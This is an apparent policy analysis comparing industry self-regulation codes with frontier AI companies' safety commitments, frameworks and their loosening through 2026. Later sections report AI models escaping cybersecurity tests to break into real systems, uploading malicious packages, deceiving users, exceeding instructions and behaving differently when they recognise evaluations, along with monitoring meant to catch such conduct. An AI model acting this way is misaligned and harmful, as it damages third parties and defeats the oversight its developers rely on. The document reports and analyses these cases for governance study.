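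Electric utilities have also managed a hazard without such a regulator. After political opposition blocked rules on toxic coal ash, the Environmental Protection Agency left utilities to follow their own voluntary plan. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling treated the case as a warning that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it, although one failure does not show that regulation would have prevented it.

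*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business summary of Andrew King's research, similarly associates effective programmes with pressure from campaigners or regulators, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. The health codes support the first two better than the third, since cigarette makers used their power to revise their code by removing its enforcement clauses.

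### Aviation: reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation safety depends partly on people reporting their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes identifying details before sharing its findings. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents.

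This system punishes less in return for information that inspectors would probably never get otherwise. This makes sense for honest errors, which nobody profits from. It would do much less about forbidden formula advertisements, which companies place on purpose and profit from.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. Both industries also have powerful regulators, so their record is weak evidence of what a consortium could achieve without one.

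### Six predictions

If the pattern in the health codes is general, it should recur in other industries where companies can profit from breaking a promise and outside enforcement is weak. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but they are specific enough that evidence could show the prediction is wrong. Assessors should decide which promises are costly and which activities the code leaves out before they look at the results.

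1. Written policy will outscore practice. When an assessor scores both on the same scale, at least three-quarters of companies with a policy will score higher for the policy, as Nestlé and Danone did. If more than a quarter do as well or better in practice, the prediction is wrong.
2. Companies will revise costly promises before cheap ones. The first commitment that a company weakens or drops will be one that could delay a product or reduce sales, not one to publish a document or attend a meeting. A majority of first revisions affecting cheap promises would refute this.
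3. Companies will cite a rival's retreat. Within a year of one leading company weakening a shared promise, at least one other will weaken the same promise and publicly give competition as a reason. American Tobacco left the cigarette code soon after Lorillard, and Nestlé said that it could not end discharge packs alone. The prediction fails if the other companies hold to the promise for that year.
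4. Activity will move to what the code leaves out. Within three years of a code taking effect, the products or practices it omits will make up a larger share of the companies' activity than before, as coupons and sponsorship did in cigarette marketing. A stable or falling share would count against this.
5. Companies will cite the code against binding law. Within two years of adopting it, a signatory or its trade association will tell legislators or regulators that the code makes a proposed law unnecessary or premature. If a government proposes a relevant law in that time and no signatory or association makes this argument, the prediction is wrong.
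6. Companies will keep promises that outsiders can check more often than promises that only the company can check. To allow for cost, the comparison should pair promises that are about equally expensive to keep, and use audits or disclosed records to establish what happened inside the company. Equal or lower compliance with the promises open to outside checks would refute the prediction.

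## What frontier AI companies promised and what they did

Frontier AI companies have made three main sets of written safety promises since 2023: eight commitments to the White House, a joint set announced at a summit in Seoul, and safety frameworks of their own. None gave an outside body the power to rule on a breach or impose a penalty. By the end of 2024, the White House signatories had published evidence for about half of what they had promised. OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened pledges that could have delayed their models. In 2026, however, OpenAI interrupted training for safety reasons and shelved a model shortly before its planned release.

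### The promises and who could check them

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Company safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First made | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, more by February 2025 | Each company writes its own |
| Main promise | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot mitigate | Add stricter safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous capability |
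| When it applies | At once, until regulation covers the same issues | Frameworks due by the February 2025 summit in France | When the company finds that a model has reached a threshold |
| Who can change it | The White House changed the scope once | Each company revises its own framework | The company |
| Who checks | No designated body | No designated body | Mainly the company |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. As Wang and colleagues describe them, the companies promised to:

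1. have people inside and outside the company probe models for dangerous capabilities, a practice known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
3. protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are
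7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. support work on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a new model that the commitments did not cover. In September the White House extended them to any model more powerful than its maker's own best. A company could still release a cheaper or weaker model outside the commitments.

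In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers made a narrower promise to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. The institute, a government body, could check directly whether the companies kept this promise, but it had no means of making them comply.

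The Seoul commitments of May 2024 covered companies from a wider range of countries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the 16 original signatories included Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea. The British government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

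In Seoul, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which is easy to do and easy for anyone to check. This required little that was new from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had already published frameworks. The companies also pledged, according to Total Telecom, not to develop or deploy models if they could not mitigate the risks. Keeping that pledge could mean giving up a product, but it depends on each company's own view of which risks are serious and what counts as mitigating them.

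Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its commitments were conditional on what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* records that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical. Both companies test their own models and decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

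### Sixteen companies on the White House scorecard

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards people who find flaws in its AI systems. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team discussed the rest.

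The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The association's technical guidance on safety frameworks may have helped, but its members are also large developers to which the commitments apply most naturally. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. A company such as Salesforce or Palantir, which mainly sells software built on models, has less to report about protecting model weights.

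Companies had their lowest average score on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned all three points. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Even if the other five companies had each earned two points, the average would have been 20.8%. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

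Companies did best where disclosure also helped sell the product. All 16 described their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Eight companies scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, which is surprising because a scheme that rewards such reports works only if people know about it.

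#### What a disclosure score leaves out

The sixth commitment, on public reporting, was the only one in which the companies promised to publish evidence of what they did, so a zero on any other commitment does not prove that a company broke its promise.

High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking and related measures, but many of them had nothing to watermark because they made no models that produce sound or images. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material.

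The scorecard also has no baseline, so a company that had already tested its models for dangerous capabilities received the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report that includes what they changed because of it.

The researchers compare their results with an MIT Technology Review survey that asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year. Six replied. The survey found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. The two studies broadly agree, but both depend on what companies chose to reveal.

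The 53% is therefore closer to the formula companies' policy scores than to their practice scores. Nobody has scored the same AI companies on both written policy and practice, so the prediction that they will score higher on policy is untested.

### Late documents in 2025

Outsiders can check whether a company publishes a system card much more easily than whether it secures its model weights. They only have to see whether the card comes out with the model, and in 2025 it sometimes did not.

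Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, describing it as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI published a draft safety framework in February, in time for the summit in France, but missed its own three-month deadline for the final version, which it published in August. It released Grok 4 in July and the model card in August.

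The White House text gives some support to OpenAI's explanation, since it exempted models no more powerful than a company's existing best. Google's explanation is weaker because people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calling it experimental did not change the risks they faced. The model card also came three weeks late, so no one could use it to question the tests before the public had the model.

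These lapses count somewhat against the prediction that companies weaken their most demanding promises first, because publishing a document is one of the least demanding things they promised. But preparing the document takes staff time just before a launch, when a delay does the most harm to the company. Google and xAI eventually published the documents they had promised, which fits the expectation that companies keep promises when outsiders can check.

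### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their frameworks

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models.

In the revision, OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics quoted by Fortune singled out this line. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions would make a retreat visible, but the clause still made OpenAI's safety requirements depend partly on the conduct of its least careful competitor.

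Anthropic's changes are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of every version of its policy. The list includes shortfalls that the company found when it reviewed its first year, in October 2024:

- It completed one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without first changing the policy.
- Some tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.
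- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. Few companies in the older industries voluntarily disclosed breaches this small. But Anthropic itself detected the breaches, judged them and rewrote the rules. One of its remedies was to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing.

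Anthropic made a second change in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard for more capable models. The standard already did not require protection against theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but made it in the same month that it first applied the standard to its models. This shows that a company can narrow a promise just as it takes effect, though the timing does not prove that Anthropic could not have met the original wording.

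#### The end of the pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Firstpost reports that the new version removed the requirement to pause or delay training when a model's abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In a longer explanation published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that stronger models appeared before they ended.

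The company's second reason was political. It had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments and other developers to act together, but the US government was prioritising competitiveness and growth. The third reason was that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

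The third argument, which resembles Nestlé's claim that it could not end hospital discharge packs on its own, has some merit. If one developer pauses and its rivals continue, the same dangerous capability may arrive a few months later from a less careful company. But Anthropic wrote that it had recognised this problem when it adopted the original policy. Outsiders who valued the pause commitment did so because it was supposed to apply even when pausing was expensive.

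Anthropic's account also contains the best evidence that a safety framework changed a company's conduct. To comply with its own rules on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed systems that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous material, and began using them in May 2025. It described the costs of complying as reasonable. It then rewrote the framework before reaching levels at which it expected compliance to be far harder. The deterrence condition predicts this when the gain from breaking a promise grows.

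People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change but was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic can reply that it had always called the policy a living document. That is a fair defence against the charge, but it also means that nobody could have relied on the pause commitment for longer than Anthropic wanted to keep it.

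#### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It also promises a risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed for reasons such as security or privacy. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

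Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports under certain conditions and gives them complete or nearly complete versions. When Anthropic published the policy, none of its models met those conditions, although the company was running trials. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. This makes the reviews somewhat more independent, though Anthropic still selects the candidate reviewers and can revise the policy.

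In April, Anthropic also added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy.

Anthropic gave up a burdensome promise and took on less burdensome ones that outsiders can check more easily. This partly supports the prediction that companies drop burdensome promises first. However, Anthropic first loosened its commitments in 2024, when it lengthened the interval between tests. Whether testing every three months was burdensome is debatable, and depends on how often the tests would have delayed a model.

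The evidence is also mixed for the prediction that companies will weaken their commitments after a rival does. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, citing competition, ten months after OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its own requirements. But the two promises differed, and Anthropic's explanation did not mention OpenAI's clause. The prediction will look stronger if another company weakens a similar pledge by February 2027 and blames competition. As of August 2026, the most prominent move had been toward stronger commitments.

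### OpenAI's pause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also preparing a new model, Astra, and concluded on 7 August that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company next stopped models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it tested smaller ones.

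OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated systems now examine a model's reasoning and actions, and alert staff to signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

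On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. The model could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI considered its new safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold.

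OpenAI supported that decision with its own tests. In one, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave models extremely hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time. Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

#### The shelved model

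Four weeks later OpenAI abandoned the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked without asking for further instructions.

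This is the clearest case of a frontier AI company giving up a planned release for safety reasons. The company could have relied on safeguards outside the model, as it did in part for Astra, and competitors were ready to take its customers. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The Preparedness Framework alone may not fully explain the decision. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have lost less by shelving it than it would have by shelving a well-behaved model with dangerous knowledge. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

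Outside pressure had also grown. In June the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). TechSpot noted that the August slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have been especially expensive.

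In terms of the deterrence condition, the expected penalty was unusually high that summer and the gain from releasing this model was probably modest. The episode shows that a company will accept delay under those conditions, but we can't infer from it what OpenAI would do if a model looked safer, Congress were paying less attention and a rival were about to overtake it.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it later the same day. If no one had told the newspaper, outsiders monitoring OpenAI might have seen only that no new model came out in October. They also would have had no way to know about the test results if OpenAI had released the model anyway.

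### Anthropic's incident reports

Anthropic faced similar problems that summer and responded differently. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

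Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned rather than blaming the error alone, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests. In some of them, models tried to set up false identities online or to slip harmful code into open-source software. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Axios also says Meta had reported similar escapes from test environments.

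The disclosures probably did Anthropic some harm, because they gave competitors and regulators evidence against a company that markets itself on safety, shortly before it too was expected to go public. Anthropic also published a judgement about its models' behaviour that outsiders could not easily have reached without its records.

But staying silent was also risky, because the affected organisations could have discovered the intrusions and reported them, and the OpenAI incident had already brought such behaviour into the news. A company that expects others to reveal a problem may prefer to reveal it first. The four reports therefore show that Anthropic disclosed some serious incidents, but not what share of all its incidents it disclosed.

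Disclosure did not lead Anthropic to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right, since the two companies had different models and safeguards. No outside body had the access and authority to decide which company had judged the risk correctly.

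The written promises would not have predicted this difference well, since both companies had loosened their frameworks but only one paused. The severity of OpenAI's incident and the capabilities of its next model seem to explain its behaviour better than any difference between the texts.

### New promises in late 2026

Since the pause, OpenAI has proposed stricter rules for itself and others. On 28 September, the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to turn the practice into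 rules.

OpenAI has also promised, in its plan for AI policy, to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". On 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further.

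*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis of the proposal, reports that OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A common rule could reduce that disadvantage, because a developer that stopped at a threshold would know its rivals had to stop there too. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text, and wants the first safety check to examine how well people can monitor the model.

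The proposal does not specify the first threshold, what evidence a developer would need to pass the check, who would review that evidence, or who could order a pause. Until developers agree on those points, each will continue to decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

Some of the older promises are becoming legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework addressing California and European Union requirements, and Anthropic has a similar compliance document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains practices that go beyond those requirements, remains voluntary.

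## How far the comparison with health codes carries

So far, the AI record has neither refuted nor clearly confirmed any of the six predictions drawn from the health codes. The comparison works best for promises that cost a company sales, such as pausing a model, and worst for engineering promises that also protect the company. Researchers disagree about whether voluntary commitments lead to binding law or take its place. Experiments on public opinion support both views, possibly because they covered different kinds of law.

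### The six predictions so far

1. Written policy will outscore practice. Nobody can test this until an assessor with inside access scores several companies on both. There are hints of a gap. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But one reported failure is not a score.
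2. Companies will revise costly promises before cheap ones. The evidence leans this way but comes from only three companies. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 loosened requirements that could have held up a release. Early that year Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition, according to Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Anthropic's first change, to the interval between tests, is hard to classify.
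3. Companies will cite a rival's retreat. The verdict depends on what counts as the same promise. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's revisions both weakened their shared Seoul pledge on risky models, Anthropic followed OpenAI within ten months and blamed competition, as predicted. If each framework is a separate promise, the question stays open until February 2027.
4. Activity will move to what the code leaves out. *Beyond Training* describes such a shift, in which models gain more of their ability after training, where many rules do not reach. But companies adopted these methods because they work, and nobody has measured what share of their activity falls outside their voluntary promises.
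5. Companies will cite the code against binding law. The clearest example so far comes from a politician. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump, who opposes federal legislation, praised their "tremendous self-policing", while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The AI industry also opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill of 2024, according to CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*. That alone does not meet the prediction, which requires a company to argue that its voluntary promises make a law unnecessary or premature.
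6. Companies will keep promises that outsiders can check more often. The evidence is mixed. At least seven companies published or updated safety documents around the February 2025 summit, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. On the other hand, most of the developers that had promised Britain's AI Safety Institute early access were slow to give it, although the institute could easily tell. Nobody has yet compared promises of similar cost.

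### What makes AI promises easier to keep

A cigarette company that took the dangers of smoking seriously would have had to sell fewer cigarettes. An AI company can gain customers by making its model safer, because few people want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. In the deterrence condition, this benefit lowers the gain from breaking a promise, but it doesn't apply to every safeguard. It costs money to screen for requests for help with biological weapons, and most customers would not notice if the screening stopped.

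The small number of AI companies may also help. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governments can follow the work of a few firms without a massive increase in staff and expertise, and that the leaders' practices are likely to become a benchmark for others. The American nuclear industry also had few operators, but AI companies compete with each other much harder.

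*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said AI development needed to slow down, and that the industry's proposals relied partly on government regulation. But a general request for regulation commits a company to very little. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examined statements by five large developers and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. Some competitors have objected to the calls for regulation. They have reason to be wary, since a rule that suits the leaders can burden smaller rivals, as the 1960 ban on advertising tar figures did. A company's support for a specific bill that would have delayed one of its own models would be more convincing than a general request.

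AI companies also find it harder to keep their doubts private. The files that contradicted the tobacco industry's 1954 pledge stayed largely hidden for about forty years. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity, and the calls for a slowdown followed within days. Reporters saw OpenAI's internal emails about security while the Hugging Face incident was still in the news. Such disclosures make detection more likely, but the emails came out too late to prevent the break-in. People who speak out can also lose their jobs. Wildeford notes that Google dismissed employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel.

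A disaster at one AI company would probably hurt the others, as accidents did in the chemical industry. The break-in at Hugging Face led to demands for safety measures across the industry, not only at OpenAI. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the break-in, and Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This shared risk gives companies a reason to watch each other, or at least to protect the industry's image.

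### What makes them easier to break

Many broken AI safety promises would leave no victims to count, because the gravest harms they are meant to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to build, are rare or have never happened. If a careful company had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and dropping a safeguard doubled that chance, its chance of getting through ten years without a disaster would fall only from about 99% to 98%. A company that dropped the safeguard would therefore most likely have the same clean record as one that kept it.

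Rare disasters also give governments fewer chances to correct the rules. Wildeford cites a 1911 dam collapse that killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. A large enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to pass a law in response. Promises about cybersecurity are easier to judge, because the break-ins of 2026 had identifiable victims.

Outsiders can read a formula label in any shop, but they need a company's consent to test an unreleased model. Even with access, they face a limit that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out: a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, whereas nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges. The paper also cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, and reports that models adjust their output when they recognise one. Barclay cigarettes, which gave misleadingly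 low readings on testing machines, posed a milder version of this problem.

Technical change can also make a written rule obsolete. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. *Beyond Training* describes how a model that does more computing each time someone uses it might need only 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the legal threshold, to reach a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶.

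Promises based on what a model can do avoid this gap but are difficult to evaluate. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the outcomes of a clinical trial or the standards for a safe aircraft. Capabilities also change so quickly that what to check before release keeps changing.

Governments that want their own companies to beat foreign rivals are less likely to threaten them with regulation. Huamani and Chan write that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. In mid-September 2026 Congress was still far from agreeing on safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Formula makers also had American support in 1981, but formula was never central to a contest between great powers.

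A government friendly to industry can also remove binding rules while companies' voluntary promises remain. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 White House commitments stayed in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. However, nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

### Are aviation and nuclear power better guides?

Some researchers would start with industries that learned to run dangerous machines safely, rather than with health codes. Marketing codes restrain sales, while AI safety commitments mostly govern engineering. An airline does not profit from a crash the way a formula company can profit from an advertisement that its code forbids. If most AI failures come from error rather than from the temptation to profit by breaking a commitment, those industries should be a better guide. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security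 official, told Huamani and Chan that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic AI safety rules often draw on nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, because of the potential for catastrophe. Critics of nuclear comparisons object that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical limits and distinct disasters. The paper replies that its comparison is with civilian nuclear power, but this answers only part of the objection, because a power station still has physical limits that inspectors can measure.

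The contrast between marketing and engineering is less sharp than it looks. The tobacco industry's 1954 pledge concerned research, and British drinks companies promised to take alcohol out of the market. A more useful question is what a company gains by breaking a particular promise:

| AI promise | What a company gains from a breach | Closest older rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report accidental failures | Less embarrassment | Confidential reporting in aviation |
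| Protect model weights | Lower security costs, but a risk of losing a valuable asset | Accident prevention at chemical plants |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | An earlier launch | Chemical companies' self-assessments |
| Publish a system card | Staff time and less criticism | Disclosure of payments to doctors |
| Pause or withhold a model | Sales and a lead over rivals | Limits on formula promotion |

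Aviation and chemical safety are better guides than health codes to promises about preventing theft and accidents. A company has its own reasons to prevent both, although it may still spend too little because others would bear much of the harm. Pausing a model is much closer to giving up a profitable form of advertising, because rivals that continue can win the company's customers. Testing falls in between, since a company wants to know what its model can do but may not want a result that delays the launch.

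These comparisons also do not make voluntary AI promises more believable, because both industries have strong regulators. Even Simpson and colleagues, who see an important role for industry initiatives, address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators.

Liability has limits too. US law caps what the nuclear industry must pay for radiation damage from an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. *Catastrophic Liability* warns that the damage from AI failures could also exceed what ordinary compensation can cover. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than if it had to pay for all the damage from a catastrophe.

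### Do voluntary commitments prepare or displace law?

The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation replaced them, and Wildeford defends using voluntary commitments this way. Airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations, and federal aviation rules later built on them. Trying a practice voluntarily also shows governments whether it works before they require it. Courts can make a voluntary practice a legal standard even without a new statute, because judges often assess negligence by comparing a company with others in its field. But Wildeford doubts there is time for the whole process, since aviation had decades.

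Others defend self-regulation as the most that politics will allow. CEPA argues that a law like the original SB 1047 looked impossible at the federal level, but that a self-regulatory model could prove acceptable. An essay in City Journal says self-regulation offers the best prospect for sensible measures. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the September accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Political acceptance of a code does not show that companies will keep it.

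Opponents of voluntary AI commitments point to earlier promises by technology companies. *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023) compares the White House commitments to a handshake and argues that decades of experience show companies ignoring rules they wrote themselves. Griffin, a vice president at Mozilla, also criticises the absence of academics and civil society groups from the drafting. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for legislation that gives civil society a voice. The tobacco industry used voluntary codes to oppose proposed laws, which gives their concern some support.

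Experiments give more direct evidence that promises can weaken support for law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict measures such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then described a voluntary plan in which either half or all of the companies would use containers with 30% or 70% recycled content, and asked again. Even modest plans reduced support for the strict measures in all three groups.

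In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when it made a demanding one. The September accord looks closer to the weak promise. It is one page long and sets out no consequences for a breach, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). But it does not cover the whole industry, since Microsoft has not signed it.

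Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that company action can have the opposite effect. In two studies, announcements that companies were changing their practices could increase support for legislation, depending on people's political orientation. The two sets of results may be compatible, since Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies had already started to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about stricter laws. If that explains the difference, an AI company's promise to accept audits could make it easier to pass an audit law but harder to pass a law letting the government block models. Neither group studied AI, and survey opinions are only one influence on a legislature.

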